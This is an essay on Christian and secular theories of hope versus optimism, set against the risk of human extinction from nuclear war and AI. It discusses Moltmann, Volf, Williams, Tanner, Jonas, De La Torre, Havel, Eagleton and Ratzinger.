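*Theology of Hope* sold well partly because of when it appeared. In *Not optimistic*, Miroslav Volf (2004), a theologian who wrote his doctorate under Moltmann, recalls the Kennedy era, the civil rights movement, the student protests and the reforms that led to the Prague Spring. People said that hope was in the air, and the book reached the front page of the *New York Times*. Volf thinks the mood was really optimism, with a few exceptions such as the civil rights movement. He says that hardly anybody understood the book, although everybody talked about it.

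For Volf, optimism is an expectation about the future that people infer from what has already happened, assuming that events have causes. His son Nathanael could read a *Little Bear* book in kindergarten, so Volf had good grounds for optimism about first grade. His two-year-old, Aaron, threw a ball very well, but it would have been foolish to count on a professional contract. Volf thinks families, economies and politics need well-founded optimism. Hope, however, is "based on the possibilities of God irrespective of how things are". His model is Abraham, who believed God's promise when he had every ordinary reason not to. Someone in a desperate situation can therefore hope without persuading herself that things are better than they look.

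Volf exaggerates how few people understood. As early as 1968, Christianity Today's *The Theology of Hope* explained to its evangelical readers that Moltmann's hope was not for a utopia, and that Christians could not build God's kingdom by their own works. An essay from the University of Chicago Divinity School also finds that the theologies of hope from those years had little or nothing to do with optimism, although optimism was common at the time.

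Readers who missed Moltmann's distinction between hope and optimism were not entirely to blame. He defends hope as realistic by pointing to a world full of possibilities for change, an argument that would have appealed to a reformer in 1964. Roger Olson, in a note printed alongside the 1993 interview in Christianity Today, ties the early work to the optimistic spirit of the 1960s. Olson thinks Moltmann wrote his next major book, *The Crucified God* (1972), to correct the imbalance. Moltmann later admitted that he had concentrated on the resurrection partly because of the times. Volf distinguishes hope from optimism more clearly than Moltmann does anywhere in the 1964 introduction, partly because Volf leaves out the passages that owe most to Bloch.

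### Optimism over a longer range?

Volf grants that hope and optimism both involve positive expectations, so a sceptic could argue that Christian hope is a form of long-term optimism. An investor who expects a crash next year but is sure that shares will pay off over thirty years is still an optimist. A Christian who expects ruin followed by a new creation seems to be one too, with an even longer horizon.

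The Stanford Encyclopedia's definition of optimism seems to support the sceptic, because it requires only a desire for an outcome and a probability above one half. Suppose Ruth is 90% sure that God has promised a new creation and will keep the promise. She must put the chance of a good final outcome at 90% or more, even if she thinks humanity will probably destroy itself first.

Moltmann weakens his position further by calling the outcome guaranteed. Neal argues that this undermines Moltmann's own account. If the promise is still unfulfilled, hope should involve some tension between promise and fulfilment, and treating the result as certain comes close to the presumption that Moltmann condemns. Moltmann could reply that presumption means behaving as though the good had already come. A woman can be sure that her friend is on the way without serving supper before the friend arrives. But this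 reply clears him only of presumption, since someone who is certain of a good outcome still expects it more firmly than any optimist does. Aquinas is in a better position because he allows a person to be certain of God's mercy but unsure whether she will reach eternal life.

Moltmann and Volf reply mainly that hope and optimism have different grounds. An optimist infers the future from trends, while a believer trusts someone who has made a promise. If a friend says she will meet Ruth at the station, Ruth relies on her friend's word rather than calculating how often people meet trains. If nobody turns up, she will feel let down in a way she wouldn't if a weather forecast were wrong. Moltmann had this kind of trust in mind when he told Christianity Today that the truth of God's promise is not like the truth that 2 × 2 = 4.

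Trust usually rests on someone's past conduct, though. Ruth believes her friend because her friend is reliable. Moltmann similarly points to the exodus and the resurrection as signs that God is faithful, which looks rather like extrapolating from God's record. Unlike a trend, a promise can give someone a reason to expect something that has never happened before. But both can be reasons to expect something good. If a promise counts as evidence, the believer still expects a good outcome because of her evidence, and the sceptic may still call that optimism.

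The sceptic has more trouble with the object of Christian hope. A long-range optimist in Hamburg in July 1943 might have correctly predicted that people would rebuild the city and live well there, but Moltmann's friend would still have been dead. Progress can continue for a million years without doing anything for the people who died along the way, whom Christians hope God will raise. Christian hope therefore cannot be a longer version of optimism about history. The sceptic can still call it optimism about a different and much larger outcome, but he then gives up the comparison with the investor.

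Hope also depends on different evidence from optimism, since even extinction would not count against the resurrection of the dead. But Moltmann does not claim that his hope is safe from all evidence. He says that it rests on the raising of Jesus and that this separates it from a utopia. The hope would therefore lose its basis if Jesus stayed dead, which gives Moltmann a reply to the sceptic who objects that a belief no news can disturb is usually a bad one.

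Moltmann is evasive here. According to Neal, he holds that the resurrection happened but that historians cannot verify it, because they judge events by comparing them with others and nothing else resembles this one. He holds that only the end of history will confirm it. Historians may well be unable to prove a miracle, but he can hardly rest his whole case on an event in Jerusalem and then tell historians that their findings don't matter. He doesn't fully believe this himself, since he also says that the strongest historical support for the resurrection is the disciples' return at the risk of their lives. On his own account, then, Ruth should worry less about what the latest AI model means for her ultimate hope and more about whether the disciples were right.

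The sceptic's remaining objection is about what "optimism" means. If it means expecting a good outcome on any grounds, then a confident Christian is an optimist about the end of all things, and Volf's distinction does not hold. Volf uses the word more narrowly, for an expectation based on how things have been going, and in that sense she need not be an optimist. On either meaning, her confidence does not extend to the next few decades. Ruth may be 90% sure of the new creation and still have no better reason than Daniel to think that humanity will survive AI.

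## Whether hope for this world survives the possibility of extinction, 1980s to 2024

Moltmann hopes for the same earth on which the cross stood, not only for heaven, so a catastrophe on earth could threaten his hope. He therefore has to explain what becomes of that hope if human beings destroy themselves.

Moltmann had worried about the possibility of extinction for most of his career. In *Following Jesus Christ in the World Today* (1983), he recalls joining the West German protests against the atomic bomb in the 1950s. The book contains lectures he gave in 1982 to Mennonites, a Protestant group that rejects war. His hosts shared his opposition to nuclear weapons, but in their introduction they ask for a clearer distinction between what Christians can hope for the church and what they can hope for the world. That distinction is little help in the case of extinction, because no church would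 be left on earth either.

### A catastrophe without a meaning

The Book of Revelation names Armageddon as the place of a final battle, and some Christians have expected it to be fought with nuclear weapons. Moltmann (1988), in *God and the Nuclear Catastrophe*, denies that the nuclear annihilation of the world would have any apocalyptic meaning. He argues that people who hope in God should protest against the powers that make annihilation possible. He draws this hope from the Bible's stories of rescue, in which the disasters really happen, and God makes his people's hopeless situation his own and leads them out of it.

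But somebody always survived to tell those stories. The only biblical precedent for hope after everyone has died is the resurrection, so Moltmann ends with Christ, who died abandoned by God.

*The Coming of God* develops the argument by disagreeing with the philosopher Günther Anders. From the 1950s onwards, Anders complained that people were blind to the nuclear danger, which he called a "naked apocalypse" because no kingdom of God would follow the destruction. Moltmann agrees with him about the danger but objects to the word "apocalypse", which means disclosure. Jewish and Christian writers composed apocalypses to help persecuted people hold out against empires. He argues that calling nuclear war an apocalypse makes God responsible for what human beings have done.

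In *The End as Beginning*, first published in German three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Moltmann (2002) calls humanity's self-destruction "practical nihilism" and warns that people who passively expect the world to end may soon help end it. In *The Coming of God* he gives a theological reason to resist that temptation. He holds that Christ's coming ends the present order, but that no human act of destruction can bring it about. If a catastrophe could, people could force God to act by wrecking the world.

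This goes further than Pieper, who thought Revelation foretold a catastrophe within history but gave no date for it. For Moltmann, a nuclear war would be a crime or a blunder and nothing more, so a believer has no religious reason to let it happen. He also writes that Christians hope "in the downfall of the world", which must founder to be saved. He means God's judgement on violence and injustice. A careless reader could take the downfall for a nuclear war, but that would be the powerful killing everybody else, which is nearly the opposite of such a judgement.

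Moltmann also considers what hope would be like if nothing could avert the disaster any longer. It would be a stubborn endurance that keeps people from rage, depression and self-destruction, rather than the active hope with which Abraham set out from home. He warns that apathy and cynicism help to bring the end about. Apathy could make no difference if the end were unavoidable, so the warning matters most for someone like Daniel, who has decided that it is too late when it may not be.

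### Will humanity survive, and should it?

Moltmann never claims that God will keep the human race alive. *The Coming of God* says that humanity could die out as the dinosaurs did, and that pollution may already have made this inevitable without anyone knowing. People normally learn to handle a dangerous technology by making mistakes with it, but nobody would be left to learn from a full nuclear war. Moltmann sees the same problem in genetic engineering, since nobody can recapture engineered bacteria once they escape.

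After the flood, God promises Noah never again to destroy the earth with water. Moltmann says this covenant includes every later generation, but he does not infer from it that humanity is safe. The promise concerns what God will do, and people remain free to destroy themselves.

In *The Spirit of Hope*, a late collection of essays, Moltmann argues that it is good not to know whether humanity will survive. People would do nothing if they were certain of either extinction or survival, so only an open future forces them to act.

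Neither half of the argument is quite right. People who were certain that humanity was about to die could still nurse the sick, and Moltmann's own account of endurance requires them to do something like this. If they were certain that humanity would survive, they would still have every reason to prevent a war that killed a billion people. They need an open future only for the task of preventing extinction, and even then uncertainty isn't enough, because the outcome must also depend on what people do.

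Moltmann then advises his readers to act as though the future of life depended on them and to "trust at the same time that our children and we will survive and thrive". If trust means being sure of survival, he brings back the certainty he has just said would make people idle. He is more consistent if he means that people should go on raising children and planning for them without knowing how things will turn out.

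Moltmann's harder question is whether humanity ought to survive at all. The earth existed long before people and could exist without them again. He finds no answer in science, and cites the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that the universe seems more pointless the better we understand it. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that humanity has a duty to exist, but Moltmann does not try to prove one. He thinks people's answers depend on a confidence, or lack of it, that comes before any argument, and that Christians get this confidence from God's "eternal yes" to human life.

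Moltmann points out that nuclear deterrence assumes that both sides want to live. Nobody could deter a nuclear-armed state whose leaders no longer cared whether their own people survived. He saw something like this as a young man, when SS troops wore the skull and bones, and he sees it again in terrorists who boast of loving death. A love of life would not be much protection against such people if it depended on good news. Moltmann's faith lets him love life whatever the news, though unbelievers often love life too and may see no need for an eternal yes to it.

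Moltmann returned to the question in the last text he worked on. In January 2024, aged 97, he typed answers to questions that the Zurich theologian Fabienne Greuter had sent him by post, and he corrected the proofs a few days before his death on 3 June. Greuter (2025) published the exchange as *„Ich wundere mich jeden Morgen …“* ("I am amazed every morning"). In it, Moltmann says that the human experiment has neither succeeded nor failed. He thinks this is no time for technological optimism or for the apocalyptic mood of people who call themselves the last generation. Asked how the experiment might still succeed, he again wonders whether humanity must survive at all. He mentions Jonas's duty, but says he would rather hold to the poet Friedrich Hölderlin's line that where there is danger, what saves us also grows. He gives his own experience of this as the reason.

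In the same interview Moltmann remembers 1945, when Germany lay in ruins, refugees were crossing Europe and he sensed the God of hope. His testimony deserves respect, but he survived, and the prisoners who gave up and died in his camp cannot say whether anything saving grew for them. Germany also had people left to rebuild it, whereas extinction would leave nobody. Hölderlin's line may encourage people to look for a way out, but it would be false as a general rule about danger, and relying on it as one would be close to presumption.

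### Williams's dilemma

In *The Problem with Moltmann*, the Belfast theologian Stephen Williams (1996) asks what "this-worldly hope" can mean if the world might be destroyed. He accepts Moltmann's distinction between ultimate hope and hopes within history. For Moltmann, God has promised possibilities, which is enough to rule out despair even though no particular campaign is guaranteed to succeed. But Moltmann also accuses earlier Christians of giving up hope for this world in favour of hope for another, and Williams thinks Moltmann doesn't make clear enough what this accusation means.

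The objection is strongest as a dilemma. If God has promised this world a future within history, extinction cannot happen, and believers may leave the problem to him. Moltmann rejects this view because it would mean not taking the bomb seriously. If God has made no such promise, Moltmann's hope would be the same whether humanity lasted another million years or died out next week, and it is hard to see why anyone should call it a hope for *this* world.

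Williams considers three ways to make sense of Moltmann's term "this-worldly." First, it may mean only that God's future is physical, with bodies and not just souls. But a physical world that God makes after a nuclear war is hardly the historical future Moltmann talks about. Second, it could refer to the "process" of new creation that Moltmann says the resurrection started. But Moltmann insists that this process is not progress and that the world can get worse while it goes on, so Williams cannot tell what the process does. Third, the term may be a symbol, meant to encourage the right attitude to the world. Williams replies that a symbol which fits decline and mass death as well as peace no longer connects what people do in history with anything God has promised.

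Moltmann's best answer is in *The Coming of God*, which came out in English in the same year as Williams's article. Williams does not discuss the book. In the preface, Moltmann says that Christian hope follows the pattern of Christ, for whom "in the end is the beginning". Moltmann stresses that Christ's death was real and total, and that resurrection came only after it. If God remakes this creation on the same pattern, "this world" refers to what he will raise and implies nothing about how long it will last before then.

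A hope can be for this world without guaranteeing that the world will survive. A mother whose son has gone to war may hope that he will come home and also hope for the resurrection of the dead. If he is killed, her first hope is over, but she still has the second. That hope is for him in particular, even though it is compatible with his death.

Her belief in the resurrection does not make her careless about whether he is shot, either. This partly answers a suspicion that Tranter (2024) describes, that people who expect heaven and earth to pass away will not commit themselves to protecting the environment. Christians can believe that God will raise the dead and still think extinction harmful, just as they think the crucifixion was harmful even though God raised Jesus three days later.

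But this answer covers less than Moltmann wants. He lists four things that Christians hope for from God: God's own glory, the new creation of the world, "the history of human beings with the earth", and eternal life for human beings. Extinction would end that history, so the third hope can fail unless Moltmann means only that the history will be completed in the new creation. He does not say so, and he lists it alongside hopes that he thinks cannot fail. The example of the mother raises a further doubt. She protects her son because she loves him, and she would do so even if she had never heard of the resurrection.

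### Love as the motive

Williams concludes that Christians should base social action on love instead of hope, because people can love particular things without any promise about them. He says he may care for the earth out of love for God and for his dog, without needing to believe that the dog will rise again. Moltmann does seem to need such a belief. Even Richard Bauckham, a sympathetic interpreter, thought Moltmann implied a resurrection for every marigold, termite and smallpox virus.

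Williams cites Emil Brunner in support, who in the 1950s called it a fairytale of the age that people need to believe in progress in order to act. Brunner said that love is enough. Williams still gives hope a role, since hope for the new creation may help to form a person's love. He also admits that Moltmann writes about love more often than the criticism suggests, especially in *The Crucified God*.

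Love has an advantage as a reason to prevent extinction because it doesn't depend on the odds of survival. A father doesn't love his daughter less when her diagnosis gets worse, and Ruth need not care less about her neighbours when the forecasts worsen. She also doesn't have to settle what God has promised about the end of history before she acts. Believers who disagree about that, and unbelievers who think God has promised nothing, could all act from love in the same campaign.

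But love does not keep people from giving up. Aquinas gives that role to hope. Daniel may love his friends as much as Ruth does and still think nothing can be done for them. Williams partly allows for this when he speaks of "the hopeful passion of love", which leads people to act without being certain of the outcome. So he needs some hope within history, even if he doesn't need Moltmann's.

A second difficulty comes from Williams's own principle that love is for particulars. Everyone now alive is a particular person whom somebody can love, unlike people who will never exist. Love for one's neighbour therefore explains very well why it would be terrible to kill eight billion people, but less well why it would matter if nobody came after them. Williams could appeal to love for God, who may want there to be more people, but his argument would then depend on knowing something about God's purposes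 for history.

Williams also thinks some kinds of liberation matter more for salvation than others. In his view, a poor and oppressed woman who trusts God is nearer to God's kingdom than a comfortable man who ignores him. When Christians have to choose, they may therefore give political liberation less weight than reconciling people with God. But people have to be alive to hear the gospel, so a believer with one free evening a week may still have reason to spend it on AI policy rather than evangelism.

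### Tanner and a hope that needs no future

The American theologian Kathryn Tanner goes further than Williams by asking whether Christian hope needs a future at all. Her essay "Eschatology without a Future?" appeared in *The End of the World and the Ends of God* (Polkinghorne and Welker, 2000), a collection by scientists and theologians. Larson (2003) writes in *Modern Science and “the Blessed Hope”* that Tanner explores what Christians could still affirm if the universe is headed for permanent destruction.

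Other theologians have thought they could affirm very little. The theologian Nürnberger quotes Ted Peters, who wrote that Christian faith would be proven vain if the universe ran down as the law of entropy predicts. John Macquarrie thought that such an end might prove this. On their view, Christian hope includes a prediction about the cosmos that physicists could in principle refute.

Tanner avoids the prediction. Michael Welker's *Realistic Eschatology* summarizes her argument that God's saving relation to the world holds for its past and present as well as its future. On this view, eternal life is a new pattern of relationships that people can already share in, even while they suffer, and death cannot cut creatures off from it. In a review of her book *Jesus, Humanity and the Trinity*, Placher (2002) explains that she follows Aquinas and Karl Barth in suggesting that past, present and future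 might all be preserved in God's eternity, so that nothing would be lost even after the solar system has ended. Placher considers her more radical than Aquinas or Barth because it is unclear whether she expects a bodily resurrection, and he says she comes close to "replacing hope for the future with confidence in eternity". Joseph Ratzinger also separates eternity from the future.

Tanner does not think this makes people passive. In Welker's account, people who are grateful for the life God gives them will fight injustice, exclusion and poverty, which belong to what she calls the realm of death. Their aim is not to bring history to a successful end. Placher adds that for Tanner, people act this way because no other way of living fits how things are, not because God needs help or they have a debt to repay.

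Tanner's position is a strong one for somebody whose campaign may fail. If Ruth spends ten years on AI policy and the laws never pass, she has still lived as she should, and no forecast could have shown that she was wrong to do it. Tanner also avoids Williams's dilemma, because she does not claim that God has promised this world a future within history.

Tanner is writing about the death of the sun, which nobody can prevent, so it makes sense to look for a hope that does not depend on the sun's survival. But people can prevent a nuclear war, and the same hope might make them feel less urgency about doing so, since in both cases God would keep everything that had ever been. Tanner would certainly condemn the killing. It is less clear how she could object to history ending early, if its length makes no difference to anyone's life in God.

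Her view may also offer the victims less than it seems to. In the same collection, Moltmann writes about people whose lives were cut short, such as the friend who died beside him in Hamburg, a baby who died at birth, and a boy run over at the age of four. He argues that God must complete these lives. Preserving them as they were would leave the boy four years old for ever. Welker reports that Volf also thinks saying that God takes time up into eternity is not an adequate answer to death. This objection applies especially to extinction, which would cut short the lives of everyone on earth at once.

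The three views differ most over how a war that kills half of humanity compares with one that kills everyone. Williams can say that both wars are contrary to love, and that the second kills twice as many people whom someone ought to love, but he would need another argument to show that it is more than twice as bad. Tanner can say that neither war separates anyone from God, which is a comfort but does not distinguish between them.

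Moltmann has a reason that applies specifically to extinction. He told Greuter that human beings are God's hope for the earth, and that God never gives up hope in them "so long as" there are any. After the first war there would still be people in whom God could hope, but after the second there would be none, and God would have lost something he would have kept if anyone had survived. Of the three, this is the most direct argument against letting humanity die out, but it is also the hardest for many Christians to accept, because if God already knows how history ends, it is difficult to see how he could hope for anything.

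## Arguments that hope weakens action, 1979 to 2017

Williams doubted that Christians need hope to act. Other critics say that hope hinders action. This complaint is old. Vainio cites Spinoza, who thought that hope always comes with fear and leaves people open to manipulation, and Nietzsche, who called it the worst of evils because it prolongs people's torments. Hans Jonas and Miguel De La Torre make more practical complaints. Jonas worried that hopeful people would gamble with technology, and De La Torre worried that they would leave the poor in poverty.

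### Jonas's rule

Jonas (1903-1993), whose duty to preserve humanity Moltmann mentioned to Greuter, was a German-born Jewish philosopher. His 1979 book *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* ("The Principle of Responsibility"), published in English as *The Imperative of Responsibility*, is a reply to Bloch's *The Principle of Hope*. In the preface, which the University of Vienna's *Hans Jonas (1903-1993)* excerpts, he says that the promise of modern technology has turned into a threat. He argues that people need a new account of their duties because they now have to ask whether the human species will go on existing, which earlier moralists never had to do. He bases this account on metaphysics, not religion.

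His rule is that when people cannot tell where a powerful technology will lead, and humanity itself is at stake, they should give predictions of doom more weight than predictions of bliss. He does not mean that the gloomy predictions are more likely to be true. He has several reasons for leaning their way all the same:

- Evolution proceeds by small steps and can afford many mistakes. Engineers take large steps quickly, most large changes to a complicated system make it worse, and there may be no time to correct them.
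- People are free to take the first step with a new technology, but the later steps become harder and harder to refuse.
- Humanity already has something worth keeping, including its ability to tell good from bad, so it is not in the position of a gambler with nothing to lose.

Jonas's last reason is about consent. Everyone who acts unavoidably risks some of other people's interests, but he thinks nobody may risk everything other people have in order to make their lives better. A statesman may risk his nation's existence in a war to save it from destruction, but not for a more glorious future, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil.

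Suppose a project has a 95% chance of abolishing disease and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Someone who multiplies benefits by their probabilities might go ahead if she values the end of disease highly enough. Jonas would forbid it however much she valued it, and Clare's 1% would not persuade him either.

Jonas adds a method, the "heuristics of fear". He argues that people often find out what they value only when they imagine losing it, and that a distant danger does not frighten anyone by itself, so they have a duty to picture it and let it frighten them. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes him: "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming." He thinks it would be very unjust to mock the alarmists if things turned out well. Hinton defended his 10% figure in much the same way.

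The rule works best when one option is dangerous and the other is safe, and helps much less when every option carries some risk of extinction. Jonas's exception for averting the greatest evil also leaves a large loophole, since an AI company could say that it must build a dangerous system before a more reckless rival does. To judge that excuse, people have to estimate how likely each disaster is, although the rule was meant to make such estimates unnecessary.

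Fear may also fail to produce the action Jonas wants. 배 (2023), a Korean critic who accepts Jonas's ethics of responsibility, doubts that the heuristics of fear works in practice against ecological problems. 배 cites the philosopher 임홍빈, who sees no need for responsibility to come with apocalyptic fear, and Roberto Franzini Tibaldeo, who accepts in *The Heuristics of Fear* (2015) that fear can motivate responsible action but questions how effective it is.

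Jonas had anticipated part of this. As 배 quotes him, the fear that belongs to responsibility encourages people to act rather than holding them back. That kind of fear needs some hope. Someone who smells smoke looks for the exit because she thinks there may be one. Jonas himself counts hope among the conditions of all action at the end of his book, where he sets responsibility against Bloch's hope but denies that he is setting up a "principle of fear". Funarte, Brazil's national arts foundation, quotes him as writing that his own hope "ultimately rests on human reason".

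Jonas therefore opposes optimism as a reason for taking risks, and he opposes Bloch's hope for a perfected humanity. According to a speech printed by the Friedenspreis des Deutschen Buchhandels (1987), the German book trade's peace prize, his real target is the modern myth of endless progress. Even that criticism may be too sweeping, since Suarez Muller argues, drawing on Martin Buber and Ernest Callenbach as well as Bloch, that a properly worked-out utopianism includes responsibility. Nothing in Jonas's rule counts against Ruth's hope that humanity will survive, but the rule does count against a believer who would risk everyone's life because she trusts God to raise the dead. Other people may not share her belief and have not agreed to the risk.

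### De La Torre's case for hopelessness

De La Torre, a Cuban-born Christian ethicist at the Iliff School of Theology, wrote *Embracing Hopelessness* (2017) partly against Moltmann. He dates his change of mind to a trip with students to Cuernavaca, Mexico, where they met people living in dirt huts beside an abandoned train station. One student said afterwards that she had seen hope in a little girl's eyes. In *Struggle and Hopelessness* (2019), De La Torre recalls telling her that the girl would stay poor, and so would her children and grandchildren. He thought the student was imposing hope on the girl to avoid thinking about how her own comfort depended on the girl's poverty. *An ethic that screws with the system* (Waltemath, 2025) reports that he now says people who see hope in such a child can leave her to God.

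His second example is the sign over the gate at Auschwitz, which told prisoners that work would set them free. A prisoner who believed he might survive by keeping quiet would not resist, and he would probably die anyway. Frankl drew nearly the opposite lesson from the camps, since he thought prisoners died when they lost hope. Both could be right, because the same hope that helps one prisoner survive might also stop a whole barracks from rebelling.

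De La Torre also dislikes a story that preachers tell about a girl who throws stranded starfish back into the sea after a storm. When a grumpy old man objects that she can't save them all, she answers that she can save this one. De La Torre identifies with the old man. He argues that if everyone admires the rescued starfish, they stop noticing the thousands rotting on the sand.

These examples depend on De La Torre's view of history. In *Toward a Theology of Hopelessness*, he rejects Martin Luther King's belief that the arc of the moral universe bends towards justice. He thinks there is no arc, and that capitalists and communists who promise a better future are telling secular versions of the story of salvation. He prefers Walter Benjamin's image of an angel facing the past while a storm drives him backwards into the future and the wreckage piles up in front of him. If history has no direction,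 nobody can excuse a massacre as a step towards a better future.

In *What do you do when the God of liberation fails to liberate?*, De La Torre argues against Moltmann that a promise God delays until after people die is broken for them, and that those who look forward to its fulfilment can neglect what they ought to be doing. He says that among dominant Christians, hope has more often produced comfort in the present than change in the future.

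De La Torre is unfair to Moltmann in one respect. Ferguson, in *Ethics professor Miguel A. De La Torre brings NEXT Church crowd…*, reports him as saying that theologians like Moltmann expect to look back and find that it all makes sense. But Moltmann denied that a nuclear holocaust would have any meaning, and he did not think the new creation would grow out of progress. De La Torre's complaint about delay is stronger. Moltmann can say that God will raise the people who died in the camps, but that did not get any of them out. He can also say that hope ought to make Christians fight injustice now. De La Torre argues that it mostly hasn't, a claim about churchgoers' behavior that he supports with anecdotes.

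### What he recommends, and how theologians reply

De La Torre does not tell people to give up. The Spanish verb *esperar* means both to hope and to wait, possibly for something bad, and he wants to know what people should do while they wait. He distinguishes despair, which makes a person curl up in a ball, from desperation, which makes a migrant pick up two jugs of water and walk into the desert. (Vainio uses "desperation" for panic and loss of control, so the word needs some care.)

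He recommends what he calls an ethics *para joder*, a vulgar Spanish phrase for screwing with the system, to people who cannot win. His models are the tricksters of the Bible, Jesus overturning the bankers' tables in the temple, and the Young Lords, a New York street gang that took up activism. The city was not collecting their neighbourhood's rubbish regularly, so they piled it up on Third Avenue and set it on fire. The police jailed them, but reporters from the *New York Times* also came, and regular collections followed.

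He also makes a practical argument. He jokes that social workers last between six months and three years before they go into real estate, because they started out expecting to change the world. He has worked for immigrants for more than a decade, during which things got worse. He says he is not burnt out, because he never thought he would win and does the work because it defines who he is.

But De La Torre's examples involve hope. Waltemath quotes him explaining that migrants go because "at least you might have a chance". On the standard account, a migrant who wants to reach safety and thinks she might is hoping, even though she isn't an optimist. The Young Lords, another of his examples, wanted their rubbish collected. Even the trickster in his lecture creates chaos "in the hopes that new opportunities may arise".

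The Christian Century review *Miguel De La Torre's ethic of hopelessness* (2018) observes that what he calls hopelessness looks a lot like what many readers call hope, and that he could have attacked a much stronger version of the theological virtue. De La Torre objects to hoping that everything will work out for the best, not to hope in God. But the reviewer also thinks the burden of proof should perhaps be on Christians, because they have made so many lives hellish.

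McCarty (2020) makes two further criticisms of De La Torre in *The Power of Hope in the Work of Justice*. De La Torre's definition of hope does not match how other scholars, especially those from oppressed communities, use the word, and he does not explain how hopelessness could sustain a movement long enough to change a society. McCarty also points to oppressed people who have drawn on hope in order to act. De La Torre calls hope a middle-class privilege, but these examples show that comfortable people are not the only ones who have it. He can still argue that many comfortable people misuse it.

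Others try to keep his criticism without giving up hope. Flores (2023), in *A Beautiful and Dangerous Memory*, reads him alongside Kelly Brown Douglas, a theologian who recovers hope by interpreting the cross, the lynching tree and the resurrection together. Flores suggests that both break false images to recover true ones. Her example is #SprayTheirNames, a set of murals that artists made in response to state violence against Black people. She argues that such images can present both the killing and the promise of resurrection without either cancelling the other.

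*Hope Embracing Hopelessness* (2024) proposes that a hope based on process theology answers De La Torre better than Moltmann's does. Process theologians generally hold that God persuades creatures and cannot force them, so in their view God did not allow Auschwitz while having the power to stop it. A serious drawback is that a God who could not stop Auschwitz may also be unable to guarantee a new creation.

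Speaking to the audience Ferguson describes, De La Torre said his message was for the few people of colour in the room. His argument may therefore apply less well to extinction. Hopelessness may well move people to act when staying where they are means death, but Daniel has also lost hope, and he stays at home because his life there is tolerable. He can put off thinking about AI, while a migrant cannot put off thinking about hunger.

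The advice to fight without caring about winning also suits some causes better than others. Standing with a family facing deportation is worth doing even if the deportation goes ahead, but preventing extinction is mostly worth doing for the result. A campaigner who didn't mind losing would have less reason to find out which policies reduce the risk. Creating chaos and seeing what happens is a reasonable tactic for people with little to lose, but Jonas's rule counts against it when everyone's life is at stake.

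### Havel and Eagleton

Václav Havel, the Czech playwright, had spent years in prison as a dissident when he gave the interviews that became *Disturbing the Peace* in 1986. In them he described hope as "the certainty that something makes sense, regardless of how it turns out", and said a hopeful person need not be convinced that things will end well. In the extract on the Havel Center's *Disturbing the Peace* page, he adds that the deepest hope comes from "elsewhere". In a related text, the University of Notre Dame's *Never Hope Against Hope*, he calls hope a state of mind that nobody can delegate to anyone else.

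Hope in Havel's sense means working for something because it is good, whatever its chances. When he described it, communist rule in Czechoslovakia looked permanent. It collapsed in November 1989, and he was president by the end of the year. The collapse shows what a country can lose if people act only when the odds are good, since nobody would then have been ready for it. It doesn't prove Havel right, because he had made no prediction.

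Havel's account of hope has two weaknesses. The first is that it may not describe hope, because people usually hope for something that might happen, and a person can be certain that her action makes sense without hoping that anything will come of it. Daniel could agree that Ruth's letters are admirable and still see no future. The second is that fanatics are also certain that what they do makes sense, so Havel needs an independent way of telling which causes are good. Vainio reports Patrick Shade's objection that a hope cut off from evidence may lead people to act irrationally or immorally.

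Terry Eagleton, a British Marxist critic with a Catholic upbringing, thinks hope should be based on evidence. His *Hope without Optimism* grew out of lectures he gave in Virginia in 2014, according to Ramos's *Terry Eagleton, Hope without Optimism* (2018). Eagleton's optimist expects improvement by temperament, as Prospect's *Book Review* (2015) explains, and so deserves no credit for being cheerful. Hope, Eagleton writes, "needs to be underpinned by reason" (quoted in Times Higher Education's *Hope without Optimism, by Terry Eagleton*). He also thinks optimism is politically conservative, since people who trust the future usually do so because they believe the present is basically sound.

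Eagleton (2015) argues that real hope is tragic. People who have it admit defeat and loss without giving in to them, and it is as opposed to complacency as it is to despair. In his last chapter he cites a line from *King Lear*, that things are not at their worst so long as someone can say "This is the worst". He infers that hope would run out only when people could no longer recognise cruelty and injustice. This is a good account of hope after most disasters, but it does not apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to say the line.

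Eagleton and Havel both separate hope from optimism without needing God to do so. Eagleton borrows freely from theology, but his hope needs only reasons, and a bad enough forecast could remove them. Havel's case is less clear, because he traces hope to something transcendent but says that, unlike Christians, he can say nothing concrete about it. He can therefore explain why a person should keep working, but he cannot offer anything to hope for if the work fails.

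Vainio's account includes unbelievers. His example is Marcel, who wrote in occupied France in 1942 that to stop hoping for the country's liberation would be a kind of betrayal. Vainio calls this "transcendent hope" and treats it as a commitment to bringing the future about. An atheist can make this commitment, and others can blame him for abandoning it. Vainio reserves "absolute hope" for the hope that believers receive from God. An atheist's commitment can survive terrible odds, but unlike absolute hope, it has no object left once France, or humanity, is beyond saving.

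### When hope excuses inaction

The student in Cuernavaca shows that some hopes excuse inaction, so anyone who defends hope has to explain why theirs is different. One test is to ask what a person would do if she lost her hope. The student's hope that the girl would be all right replaced action, because without it she would have had to help or admit that she wasn't going to. Ruth's hope depends on there being something she can do, and if she stopped believing that humanity could survive, she would have no reason to write to her member of parliament about AI.

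Bruce Robbins gives another example of hope getting in the way. A mother whose daughter has disappeared refuses to consider the probabilities, so she never asks why her daughter might have left, which could have helped her find her. Robbins argues that hope, unlike faith, has to include some effort to get what it wants. The philosopher Victoria McGeer, in Vainio's summary, distinguishes wishful hoping, in which people have unrealistic expectations or misjudge what they can do, from willful hoping, in which fear drives them on and they fail to see the harm they may cause. Willful hoping can lead to action, as it may in an AI developer who races ahead out of fear of a rival.

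Ultimate hope is harder to judge by this test. If Ruth stopped believing in the resurrection, she might work harder for humanity's survival, because this life would be all that anyone had, or she might lose heart. The effect of her belief depends on whether she treats the resurrection as a substitute for the lives that AI might end. De La Torre would be right about her if she ever gave it as her reason for staying at home.

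## Ratzinger's hope for eternity and its use on existential risk, 1969 to 2024

De La Torre suspects that many believers treat the next life as a substitute for this one. Joseph Ratzinger (1927-2022), the German theologian who became Pope Benedict XVI in 2005, argued that eternity is not a period that follows this life, and that hope for it can therefore change what people do now in a way that hope for a better future cannot. He thought that people who see the two lives as competing for their attention mistakenly imagine that eternal life starts when this one stops. Piotr Wygnanski, a Catholic priest, has applied this argument to the risk that humanity destroys itself.

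### The fruit that Tantalus could not reach

In *La fe cristiana en la vida eterna*, the Spanish translation of a lecture he gave in Prague, Ratzinger (1992) describes eternal life as a quality of existence. He thinks an endless series of moments would be unbearable, which may be why many people say they don't want to live for ever. To him, eternal life is a life wholly taken up with God's love, which people can begin to share in before they die, though only in fragments.

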